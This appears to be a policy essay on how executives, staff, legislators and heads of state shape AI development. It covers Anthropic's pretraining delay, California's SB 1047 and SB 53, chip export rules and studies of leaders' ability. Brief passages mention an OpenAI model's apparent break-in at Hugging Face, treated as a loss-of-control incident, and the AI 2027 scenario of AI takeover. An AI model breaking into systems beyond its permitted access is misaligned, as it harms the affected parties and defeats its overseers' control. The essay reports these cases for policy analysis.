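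The letter ends with the line "OpenAI is nothing without its people", which employees had posted widely on social media in 2023 to get Altman back. In 2023 the staff could follow a popular chief executive to a rich investor. In 2026 there was no such offer, and the three urged their former colleagues to keep holding OpenAI to its mission rather than leave. According to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier, but signing a petition is a much smaller sacrifice than resigning. The events of 2023 are good evidence that staff can defeat a board when management and investors are on their side, but little evidence of what staff could do against management and investors together.

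One of the researchers' fears, that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to stop working with METR, has not come true so far. In mid-November, the company's post "Our first phase of embedded assessments" announced agreements with METR and three other organisations to assess its work from the inside. The assessors can publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

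### Anthropic's six weeks

Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. Lotz reports that the delay runs from November to January and that Amodei said Anthropic would extend it if needed. The company wanted more time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who steals them run it.

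Ordinary shareholders could not have stopped him. Anthropic had just sold shares to the public, but those shares carry little control. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that a holding company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders has a single special share with 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything, so someone who bought every other voting share would still have only 49.9 percent. If most of the founders can't agree, the special share's votes follow those of the public shareholders. The special share disappears if the holding company has fewer than three founders for 90 days.

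Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special share that lets its trustees elect a majority of the board. The trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by TechCrunch, adds that the founders elect three directors and the trust elects four. A board committee can reject the trust's choice for one of its four seats and let Anthropic's employees fill it by a vote. If the founders' three directors ever opposed the trust's other three, that vote could determine who controls the company. Anthropic's staff therefore have a small, formal version of the power that OpenAI's staff took in 2023.

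These rules weaken one argument from competition. In Gan's model of three racing companies, a board would have good reason to replace a chief executive who slowed down a lot. Anthropic's shareholders can't force its board to do that. The company is also a public benefit corporation, a legal form that protects directors from investors' lawsuits when they put safety ahead of profit. Investors can still exert pressure without votes, as Microsoft did at OpenAI. Anthropic has to pay for chips, and its non-voting shareholders include Google and Amazon.

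Amodei may be fairly replaceable in this decision. If another co-founder had been chief executive, the company would still have had the same trust and the same founders, and it might well have ordered the same delay. A chief executive hired by ordinary shareholders would have been less likely to order it. Much of the credit or blame may therefore belong to the people who designed the company's structure, including Amodei as a founder.

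The delay seems to have affected the field much less than it affected Anthropic. The AI Futures Project modelled the delay, and its median estimate was that dangerous capabilities would arrive 2 to 3 days later, though it suspects this is slightly too low (Eli Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

A six-week delay can set Anthropic back by less than three days because the company postponed only one training run. Its staff can still improve existing models, run smaller experiments and look for better training methods, so they will have more improvements to use in the big run when it starts. As a rough analogy, if research went 6 percent slower for 42 days, the company would lose about two and a half days of progress.

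Even if Anthropic stopped all its research, competition would limit the delay. If it were 30 days ahead of its nearest rival, stopping would delay a new capability by at most 30 days, because the rival would reach it by then. If Anthropic were behind, stopping wouldn't delay the capability at all. A chief executive with almost complete authority inside a company can therefore have very little influence over when a technology arrives.

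A less noticed decision could matter more. Amodei also said that Anthropic would experiment with waiting 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making later models more capable. Amodei's proposals for legislation include a longer wait of 60 to 90 days for all frontier companies. Lifland gives these median estimates, which are very uncertain:

| Wait before using each new model for capabilities research | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
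|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The estimates assume that the wait continues for as long as AI is rapidly speeding up its own development. They also generously assume that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement.

A short wait to use a new model can have a larger effect than a single six-week delay because it happens again with every model. Suppose researchers work at 80 percent of their potential speed during the wait because the new model isn't yet helping them build the next one. Each 14-day wait then sets the company back 2.8 days, or about 17 days after six models.

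Anthropic delayed pretraining to try to make the model safer and harder to steal, so the delay shouldn't be judged only by how many days it added. According to a passage by Amodei that StanislavKrym quotes, US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A theft could erase that lead. If six weeks of security work lowered the chance of a theft by 5 percentage points, and a theft would bring a rival forward by nine months, the work would keep that rival about 13 days further back on average. These numbers are invented, but they show how the security work could easily matter more than the delay.

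Lifland doubts that any number of such measures would be enough. Amodei wrote that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Lifland thinks that would take many years of slower development, much longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement, which a chief executive can argue for but can't sign.

### Setting an example

Amodei defends his own influence more by arguing that rivals copy good practices than by pointing to delays. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company adopts a responsible practice and its rivals copy it to avoid losing staff and customers. When someone joins Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that after a few people have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested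 in the practice.

If this works, it could overcome much of the problem in Gan's model, where one company's caution achieves little unless its rivals follow. It would also make researchers and executives partners, since researchers create the threat by choosing where to work and an executive uses it.

There is some evidence of imitation. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with about the same access as employees. Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI on 12 September, the same day that Axios covered Amodei's essay. But Altman had other reasons to do so. Outside investigators had just spent the summer examining the Hugging Face break-in, and hundreds of OpenAI employees signed the Pacing the Frontier petition, though it isn't clear whether they signed before or after his promise. Amodei's example may have slightly hastened a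 decision that was already likely.

Executives also adopt ideas from staff. Korbak and colleagues credit Wang with coining the term "pacing" for deliberately controlling the speed of AI development. The petition then popularised the term, and the chief executive of a rival company has since used it in the titles of two essays.

Setting a good example works best for the leading company, as Amodei admits, but staying in the lead also speeds up the whole field. He rejects a full stop as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. As a commenter on StanislavKrym's post explains the reasoning, stopping alone is a bad bet if a company thinks things have an 80 percent chance of going well when it builds the technology quickly, but only a 60 percent chance when anyone else does.

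But every chief executive can believe this. If the heads of three companies each think they are 20 percentage points safer than the others, at least two of them are wrong, and all three will keep developing AI. So a leader's ability to judge their own trustworthiness may matter as much as their judgement about technology.

### People who changed employers

Several AI companies exist because researchers left older ones. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, warn against assuming that the present industry was inevitable. They look for "leverage nodes", decisions where a small change had large effects later, and trace how people moved to companies such as Thinking Machines Lab, xAI and the French company Mistral AI.

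The founding of Anthropic is the clearest example of a departure that changed the field. After Altman made OpenAI's 2019 deal with Microsoft, some people on Amodei's team thought it gave Microsoft more access to their technology than Altman had led them to believe, according to 中国企业家杂志's account of Hao's book. Amodei and several colleagues later left and founded Anthropic. Other disagreements probably contributed, but Altman's handling of the deal may have helped create OpenAI's strongest competitor.

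Anthropic's founders had good jobs and could easily have decided not to start the company, and the results of their decision have lasted. It is less clear whether someone else would have done the same. Another group would probably have started a company to compete with OpenAI, as Mistral's founders did after leaving Google DeepMind and Meta, but it might not have cared as much about safety or adopted an unusual structure like Anthropic's.

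It is also unclear whether founding Anthropic made AI safer. In Gan's model, going from two racing companies to three raises the chance of catastrophe by 22 percentage points. By that illustrative figure, a third company would leave the world better off only if its research or its influence on others reduced the risk by more than 22 points. Amodei believes that Anthropic's record justifies the strategy, but someone who thinks OpenAI and Google would have moved more slowly without Anthropic could disagree.

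Hiring individual researchers seems to change less. In 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, who controls Meta through special voting shares, tried to make the company a leader in AI by spending heavily. Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new superintelligence laboratory. Meta also made very large offers to researchers at rival companies, reportedly including the $250 million package mentioned earlier. But in December 2026 the strongest public models still came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

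This doesn't prove that Meta overpaid the researchers. Meta might have fallen much further behind without them, and a four-year contract signed in the summer of 2025 has more than two years left. But OpenAI stayed among the leaders after losing people to Meta, which suggests that it could replace most of their work, as the German universities Waldinger studied apparently could not. OpenAI can offer new recruits money, computers and interesting colleagues.

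Nobody could outvote Mark Zuckerberg at Meta, so he was free to spend more on a small group of researchers than most other chief executives would have. The results so far are limited, and his decision may have affected the field mainly by raising researchers' pay everywhere. Anthropic's founders, by contrast, gained control over a research programme, a budget and release decisions when they left OpenAI. Researchers may change the field most when they become decision-makers, which makes it harder to say which group deserves the credit.

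### Why famous cases can mislead

Journalists covered these events because they were dramatic. OpenAI's release of three GPT-6 models in September 2026 drew much less attention than its decision to shelve one. The safety staff may have been content with all three releases, or executives may have overruled their objections. The public may see the same headline whether staff object once and succeed or object to 20 releases and succeed once. Estimating the staff's influence requires knowing how often their objections succeed, and only the companies know that.

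Most of the available cases also come from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose employees and executives often argue in public. Google DeepMind and the leading Chinese companies make similar decisions with fewer open letters and leaked memos. A study of well-documented cases will tend to find that personal conflicts matter, because conflicts produce the documents.

Even when a decision is well documented, people have to guess what would have happened without it. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining a group of models and planned to spend the next six weeks on later stages of training anyway. If so, the delay may have barely slowed the company. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a deception, since Amodei had made the claim so publicly. Neither can check what schedule Anthropic would have followed without Amodei's decision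 to wait.

Nvidia, which makes most of the advanced chips used for AI, may provide a cleaner comparison. According to 中国企业家杂志, Jensen Huang resigned with immediate effect on 12 November 2026 after running the company for 33 years, and the chief financial officer, Colette Kress, took over temporarily. Researchers could compare Nvidia's decisions before and after the resignation, much as Jones and Olken compared countries. But this is a single case, and Nvidia gave no reason for the resignation, so its timing may be related to the company's prospects, a problem that deaths in office avoid.

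## What the record of governments shows

Governments leave a fuller record than companies do. Legislatures publish their votes, and a governor who vetoes a bill usually explains why in writing. The explanation may not be the real reason, but readers can check it if the same official later faces a similar choice. Governor Gavin Newsom of California, for example, vetoed an AI safety bill on 29 September 2024 and signed another exactly a year later.

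### Two bills in California

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote both bills. SB 1047 would have made developers of the largest AI models take precautions against catastrophic harm, with a new state board to oversee them. SB 53 mainly makes companies publish the precautions they take. The legislature passed both easily, according to the bill-tracking pages *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (FastDemocracy) and *CA SB53* (LegiScan).

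| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| First Senate vote | 32–1 | 37–0 |
| Assembly vote | 48–16 | 59–7 |
| Final Senate vote | 30–9 | 29–8 |
| Governor's decision | Veto | Signature |

AI researchers were involved in SB 1047 from early on. According to the supporters' account on Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, Wiener had been going to gatherings in San Francisco where young researchers, entrepreneurs and activists discussed the future of AI. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit started by the researcher Dan Hendrycks, then co-sponsored the bill. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called it "the bare minimum for effective regulation". Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, also signed a second letter of support, which Axios describes in *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024).

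Other eminent researchers opposed the bill, including former Google Brain leader Andrew Ng, Stanford's Fei-Fei Li, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist (Fortune, 2024). Li was probably the most influential, because Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House, cited her when opposing the bill. Li had also founded an AI company with backing from Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that campaigned against the bill. With famous scientists on both sides, Newsom could have found expert support for either decision.

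Executives disagreed too. OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed SB 1047, while Elon Musk and his company xAI supported it. Anthropic came to favor the bill after Wiener amended it. According to KQED, one important amendment stopped the state's attorney general from suing a company for negligent safety practices before a catastrophe had happened. Californians favored the bill by 62 percent to 25 in a poll whose wording both sides had agreed on, Astral Codex Ten reports.

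In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that this could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill would have applied strict rules to even the most basic uses of a large model. He agreed that California should act before a catastrophe and might have to act alone, but he wanted rules based on more evidence.

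SB 53 casts doubt on Newsom's main objection because it also focuses on the largest models. It covers models that take more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, and its full requirements apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Zvi Mowshowitz had argued on his blog, thezvi, that Newsom would have been even more likely to veto a broader bill. He suggested that Newsom was worried about harming the industry, had given in to lobbying or was thinking about running for president. Size thresholds seem unlikely to be why Newsom vetoed SB 1047, though he may have changed his mind about them between the two bills.

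The Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) reports that Google and Facebook together spent nearly $800,000 lobbying California's government in the first half of 2024, although that covered dozens of other policies too. More than half a dozen technology executives and investors had each given over $100,000 to help Newsom survive a recall election. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* reports that one of them, Ron Conway, lobbied hard against SB 1047. Newsom also had close friends in the industry, and the chief executive of Salesforce is godfather to his oldest child.

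Days before he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom called it the rare kind of bill where "it depends on who the last person on the call was". If he meant it, a persuasive caller may have mattered more than the governor's own judgement, although a governor also decides whose calls to take.

Newsom had wide discretion. A California bill becomes law if the governor does nothing before the deadline, so he could have let this one through without signing it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate. SB 1047 had enough support in the Senate but was six votes short in the Assembly. SB 53 had enough in both, although the legislature hasn't overridden a governor in more than forty years.

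It is harder to call him irreplaceable. Any governor of California would worry about an industry that pays for much of the state budget, and most Democrats who could win the office would know some of the same donors. A governor with fewer friends in technology might still have signed the bill. Wiener may have been harder to replace, since the legislation depended on someone writing an unusual bill and trying again after it failed.

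Researchers had more influence over the second bill, SB 53, but only after Newsom had chosen which ones to consult. On the day he vetoed SB 1047, he announced a group of experts whose leaders included Li, one of that bill's best-known critics. The group recommended more transparency, and Wiener built SB 53 around its report. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025) credits the group and also cites Congress's failure to act as a reason for the law.

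The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes a law that requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The largest developers must also summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model, and give the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Developers must report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in immediate danger. The law also protects safety staff who report dangers.

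Companies still choose their own safety standards. Before passing the bill, legislators removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to the full rules. Anthropic endorsed the bill on 8 September 2025, five days before its final vote. Other companies continued to resist, and GovTech's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill* describes a last-minute campaign against it that cost millions. This time the campaign did not lead to a veto, but the industry's objections had already made the bill much weaker.

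SB 53 requires a company to report losing control of a model as a loss-of-control incident only if someone dies or is injured. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face would therefore not qualify as one, although a separate clause about models that deceive their developers might cover it. *The Frontier Act* (Office of Representative Trahan, 2026), a federal bill from July 2026, uses nearly the same definitions but drops the condition about death or injury. If Congress passes something like it, Newsom's decision to sign SB 53 could matter more for giving Congress a template than for its effect as state law.

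### Selling chips to China

The US executive branch can change chip export rules without a new law, so the decisions of individual officials are easier to see. On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. A month earlier Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had argued that the United States should keep as large a lead as possible in certain technologies, rather than stay only a couple of generations ahead.

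Several of the officials working on chip policy had a background in research. Jason Matheny had founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, before joining the White House. Saif Khan had studied the chip supply chain at the center, including which steps depended on a few companies in the United States and allied countries, and then moved to Sullivan's staff. They had worked out where a government could intervene and then got jobs in which they could help it do so, though they weren't elite researchers in the sense of being able to build a better model.

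The general direction of the export controls probably didn't depend on the officials who wrote them. Trump's first administration had already restricted sales to the Chinese company Huawei and pressed the Netherlands to keep its most advanced chipmaking machines out of China. Biden's officials tightened the 2022 rules a year later, after Nvidia had designed slightly weaker chips for the Chinese market. Trump's second administration abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule but kept restrictions on the best chips. Three administrations from both parties supported the basic policy, which suggests that rivalry with China would have pushed most presidents towards some kind of control. The officials who wrote the rules had more influence over their timing and details.

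Decisions about particular chips have been much less steady. After the rules tightened in 2023, Nvidia made the H20, a chip that stayed within the limits. In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence to sell it in China, which in practice stopped sales. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump in July, and within days the company announced that the government would grant the licences. In August Trump said he had asked for 20 percent of the revenue and Huang had bargained him down to 15.

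In December 2025 Trump went further and said Nvidia could sell China the H200, which is roughly six times as powerful as the H20, if the government received a 25 percent cut. No rival had suddenly forced this on him, and many members of Congress from both parties objected, so a different president could easily have refused.

Huang is the obvious person to credit or blame for the H20 decision, but it's unclear how much he influenced it. He argued that China would develop its own chips faster if it couldn't buy American ones, and that keeping Chinese programmers dependent on Nvidia would help the United States. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, made a similar case. But the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked the decision to a trade deal in which China would resume supplying rare-earth magnets. If that deal was the main reason, Huang's visit may have changed little, despite its timing.

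Huang also lost at least one argument. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2025 that senior officials, including Secretary of State Marco Rubio, had persuaded Trump not to discuss sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips when he met China's leader, Xi Jinping. The H200 decision about five weeks later may have been a compromise between Huang and the officials, since it let Nvidia sell a powerful chip but not its best one.

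China's government also had a say. In the summer of 2025 it discouraged companies from buying the H20, partly to help Chinese chipmakers, so Trump could not guarantee sales by permitting them.

On 19 November 2026 the United States tightened the rules again. Chinese companies had been able to use Nvidia chips without importing them, by renting time in data centres abroad. Advanced chips now need a licence if they are for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's "BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access". Huang's resignation a week before the rule took effect probably doesn't explain the change, because officials had presumably been working on it for some time.

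The rule could have a large effect. *The Business Times*, citing unnamed sources, reported that month that the Chinese AI company Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access completely. Slowing a company that is behind gives the leaders more time before a rival catches up, though it doesn't directly delay the most advanced AI. An official can therefore give American executives more freedom to be cautious, though they may not use it. A president can take some of that freedom away by letting the executives' rivals buy better chips.

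### Trump's changing statements about AI risk

President Trump has expressed an unusually strong version of the view that leaders' ability matters most. On 14 September 2026 he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", which he said the country had. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) reports that he called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX" the same day.

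But even a very clever president has no reason to guard against a danger he thinks is imaginary.

His public position softened over the next two months:

- On 29 September he hosted the White House lunch at which AI executives signed their voluntary commitment.
- On 4 October he created a task force on AI, the "Super Intelligence Force".
- In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' "Trump says AI risks can be managed".
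- On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's "Trump warns against robust regulations".

The change in tone is real, since a president who thought every warning was part of a conspiracy would hardly talk about managing the bad elements. But none of these steps imposed a legal duty on an American AI company. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) quotes the task force's purpose as making sure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". None of the four members the article names is an AI researcher. Clayton, a lawyer, leads the task force and reports to Trump and his chief of staff. The others are the head of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the government's personnel director.

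Trump's concern about China hardly changed either. He used it in September to explain why limits on AI were a mistake and in November to explain how far they could go. It also helps explain how he could reject robust regulation on 19 November, the day his own government's restrictions on remote access to chips took effect. He is much more willing to restrict Chinese companies than American ones.

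He still intervenes with American companies. ABC News notes that the Pentagon tried to label Anthropic a security risk and that the government temporarily banned one of its more advanced models. A president evidently has a lot of power over a single company even without new legislation. Such intervention depends more on personal judgement than a general rule does, because a company can't look up in advance what will get its model banned.

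Executives had tried to change Trump's mind. Amodei, Altman and Musk had all called for more government oversight, and Altman had met Trump the week before the "hoax" posts. Huang, who thought the risks were exaggerated, got a friendly phone call from the president during a live interview. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) explains that Huang's side had the easier job because AI offered Trump a race that America was winning, a booming stock market, huge construction projects and technology billionaires competing for his attention. Altman also had access to the president, so access was clearly not enough, and it helped to tell Trump something he already wanted to believe.

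Few presidents would want to risk a stock market boom, and most would worry about China. Party also made a difference. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI oversight soon after returning to office in 2025 and didn't issue a fuller one of his own until June 2026. But according to Basu, Trump had also come to see the boom as his personal achievement and the safety warnings as an attack on it, much like the investigation into his links with Russia. Another Republican might well have opposed regulation without treating the warnings as a plot.

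The reason he softened is less clear. The summer's security incidents had alarmed people, executives were still asking for help, and AI had become a political problem shortly before the midterm elections. All three gave him reason to soften at about the same time, so the timing doesn't show which one mattered. A few statements over ten weeks are also weak evidence of a lasting change of mind.

### What Vance read

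Researchers sometimes hope to influence a government by getting their ideas to the right person, and one group appears to have reached Vice President JD Vance. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI systems taking over AI research, becoming superintelligent within a few years and, in one ending, killing nearly everyone. The following month Vance told Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* that he had read the work of an earlier guest on Douthat's podcast, referring to Daniel Kokotajlo and *AI 2027*.

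Remarkably, a small non-profit was able to reach the vice president in a few weeks, but reading *AI 2027* is far from acting on it. When Douthat asked whether the United States could pause if AI became dangerous, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well. That worry is reasonable, and *AI 2027* itself describes a race with China, so a reader could come away convinced either that America should slow down or that it should hurry.

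The administration continued to oppose regulation for well over a year afterwards. Vance may have argued for caution in private, or he may have found the scenario interesting and moved on. Showing that the scenario influenced him would require a decision he made differently because of it, and none is publicly known. The chip controls are a better example of research reaching policy, because some of the researchers were present when officials wrote the rules.

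### China's leaders

Xi Jinping probably has more room to act than any American official. Jones and Olken found that leaders' effects on economic growth came from autocracies, and Xi faces no opposition party, independent courts or contested elections. In November 2020, regulators halted the financial company Ant Group's public share sale, which would have been the largest in history, two days before it was due to happen. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Xi had made the decision personally.

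Jones and Olken's result may not fully apply to Xi, because it was strongest for autocrats without parties, and he rules through one with about 100 million members. He also can't get Chinese companies the chips they lack just by giving orders. Moonshot's fears about remote access suggest that some of the most important decisions about Chinese AI are made in Washington.

Chinese researchers do get to speak to the leadership. In April 2025 Zheng Nanning, an AI professor, lectured the Politburo, the party's top group of officials, at a study session on AI. Xi called for China to become self-reliant in AI chips and software, and for systems to give early warning of AI risks and respond to emergencies. As with Vance's reading, it isn't clear whether the lecture changed anything. Officials normally prepare such sessions carefully, and Xi had wanted technological self-reliance for years.

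Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, traced how China wrote its early AI regulations and found that scholars, government departments and companies all helped shape them, within limits that the party leadership set. Tencent, for instance, promoted "deep synthesis" as a more neutral term for the technology behind deepfakes, and regulators adopted the term in their rules. So ordinary AI policy in China may depend less on Xi than outsiders assume.

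Xi's influence would probably be greatest in a crisis or a negotiation with the United States, but these are also the situations with the least evidence. If he decided that advanced AI threatened the party's control, he could probably slow Chinese companies much faster than Congress could slow American ones. If he wrongly dismissed that threat, few people could overrule him. The treaty in *AI 2040* requires both governments to agree, so a single leader in Beijing could make it possible or rule it out.

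### How quickly officials can change

Democrats won both houses of the U.S. Congress by wide margins in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. In "The 2026 Midterms and AI", the law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas.

Voters weren't necessarily choosing candidates for their judgement about AI. Candidates from both parties talked about job losses, children's use of chatbots and the effect of data centres on electricity bills. But AI didn't seem to decide many votes outside some local races and ballot measures, according to "What the blue tsunami means for AI policy" in the newsletter Transformer. A swing against the president's party can replace a careful legislator with a careless one as easily as the reverse.

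According to the article, strong AI legislation is still much more likely than before, which means that an election can change policy without making anybody more capable. The election mostly changed which party controls the committees and decides what comes to a vote. Any bill would still need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto. *The Washington Sun* reported that in early December, members of Congress who wanted stricter chip controls in the annual defence bill were seeking his approval.

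An election can replace office-holders quickly, but only when one is due. California's term limits require Newsom to leave office in January 2027. Trump's term runs until January 2029, and the Chinese constitution no longer limits how long Xi can stay in office.

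## Tests and experiments on people who decide

New leaders may be no more able than the ones they replace. Sweden has unusually good evidence on leaders' ability because its military used to test almost every young man, usually at 18, and economists have matched the results to the jobs those men held decades later.

### How chief executives and politicians score

The tests lasted two days. A written test, much like an IQ test, measured reasoning, vocabulary, spatial ability and technical understanding. Psychologists also interviewed the men and gave them a leadership score for qualities such as persistence, emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility. Both scores run from 1 to 9, and 5 is about average. Men took the tests before university, so the scores don't reflect anything they later learned by running a company.

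In *Are CEOs born leaders?* (2018), Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer studied 1.3 million men, about 26,000 of whom ran a company at some point between 2004 and 2010. The median chief executive of a large company (assets above about $1.3 billion) had a higher reasoning score than 83 percent of men, equivalent to an IQ of about 114. Fewer than one in five of these executives scored in the top 5 percent. They stood out more in the interview, where the median executive outscored 92 percent of men.

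Politicians score a little lower than the heads of large companies. In *Who Becomes a Politician?*, Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017) found that mayors elected between 1991 and 2010 averaged 0.68 standard deviations (about 10 IQ points) above other men on reasoning, and members of parliament averaged 0.84 (about 13 points). Coming from a privileged family doesn't explain most of this advantage, since elected councillors outscored their own brothers by 70 percent as much as they outscored the general population.

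The same data allow a comparison with other professions. The scores below are for men in 2011, when politicians' averages were slightly lower than over the whole period.

| Group | Reasoning | Leadership |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 7.4 | 6.5 |
| Academic economists | 7.0 | 5.9 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 6.5 |
| Academic political scientists | 6.8 | 5.8 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 6.8 |
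| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| Chief executives, 25 to 249 employees | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| All men (1991–2010) | 5.1 | 5.3 |

Neither study has separate figures for AI researchers or natural scientists. Engineers are probably the closest group. In the data of Adams and colleagues, engineers averaged 7.1 on reasoning and 5.9 in the interview, while chief executives of large companies averaged 7.2 and 7.4. So academics and engineers reason somewhat better than politicians on these tests and about as well as those chief executives, but the people in charge do clearly better in the interview.

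Elite researchers may be far above the average academic, but this test couldn't show it because everyone in the top 4 percent gets the same score of 9. That group includes both a man who ranks one in 25 and a man who ranks one in 100,000.

### People who outscore the boss

About 17 percent of Swedish men score higher on reasoning than the median chief executive of a large company. Adams and colleagues also combined the reasoning and interview scores with height, giving each the weight that best predicted who became a chief executive. The interview counted for 58 percent, reasoning for 31 and height for 12. By this measure, ten extra centimetres of height raised a man's predicted chances about as much as nine extra IQ points. More than 60,000 men had a higher combined score than the median large-company chief executive.

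Many of them had become doctors or engineers and may never have wanted to run a company. But about 18,000 worked in corporate management, more than 100 for every large-company chief executive in the data. Perhaps many of these managers could have done the top job equally well, and luck or connections decided who got it. In that case chief executives are highly replaceable. Or perhaps the job depends on skills the military didn't test, such as knowing an industry or winning over investors, and a good chief executive may be hard to replace.

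Even if the supply of ability can't change in time, decision-makers could still be more able, because the population already includes many people who score higher than those in charge. If boards hired only from the top 1 percent in reasoning, the typical large-company chief executive would have an IQ of about 139 instead of 114.

It's much less clear that companies would be better run. Adams and colleagues studied executives who had led at least two companies. Test scores explained at most about 3 percent of the differences between executives in habits such as investing, borrowing and buying other firms. Better reasoning went with slightly lower profits, but with 18 comparisons, about one result that weak would be expected by chance. Fee, Hadlock and Pierce criticised this method because boards choose executives to suit their plans.

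Like the evidence from pay, these results cover only people who had already reached top positions. Frontier AI companies may also need more technical understanding from their leaders than a Swedish retailer does, because an executive who can't follow an argument about whether a safety test is valid has to trust someone else's summary.

### How well officials judge uncertainty

A person can reason well and still be far too sure of a conclusion. Friedman tested this on 1,894 national security officials from more than 40 NATO members and partners (*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, 2025). Most were military officers studying at colleges that prepare them for senior posts, and the rest included diplomats and intelligence staff. More than 90 percent of the students in most classes took part, so the sample isn't limited to people with a particular interest in such tests.

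Each official estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, for example that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements that officials gave a 90 percent chance were true only 57 percent of the time. When officials were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

Friedman graded the estimates with the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the estimate and the truth, counting a true statement as 1 and a false one as 0. Lower scores are better. An official who says 90 percent scores 0.01 if the statement is true and 0.81 if it is false. Statements given 90 percent were true 57 percent of the time, so their average score works out to about 0.35. Saying 60 percent for them would have scored 0.25.

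Somebody who knew nothing and always answered 50 percent would score 0.25. The officials averaged 0.28, a worse score, and 68 percent of them did worse than 0.25. They did know something, because the statements they thought likelier were true more often, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit of that knowledge. The most certain officials also tended to be the least accurate, which is a problem if boards and voters take confidence as a sign of competence.

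The officials' experience doesn't seem to have made them less overconfident. 775 people recruited online took one of the same surveys and were about as overconfident as the officials.

The wording of a question also changed the answers. Friedman asked some officials how likely it was that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and asked others how likely it was that ISIS had killed more. The average answers to such pairs should add up to 100 percent, but they added up to 110. People seem to find it easier to imagine why a statement might be true than why it might be false. A safety committee that asks "Is this model safe?" may therefore be more reassured than one that asks "Is this model dangerous?", even if both see the same test results.

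A short briefing improved officials' scores. Friedman had a randomly chosen group spend about two minutes reading how overconfident earlier participants had been. They averaged 0.274, compared with 0.291 for officials who hadn't read it (lower is better). This closed about 40 percent of the gap between the unbriefed officials' score and the score for answering 50 percent every time, so even the briefed officials would have done better by always giving that answer. He tested them only once, straight after the briefing, so they may simply have remembered to be cautious for the next 20 minutes.

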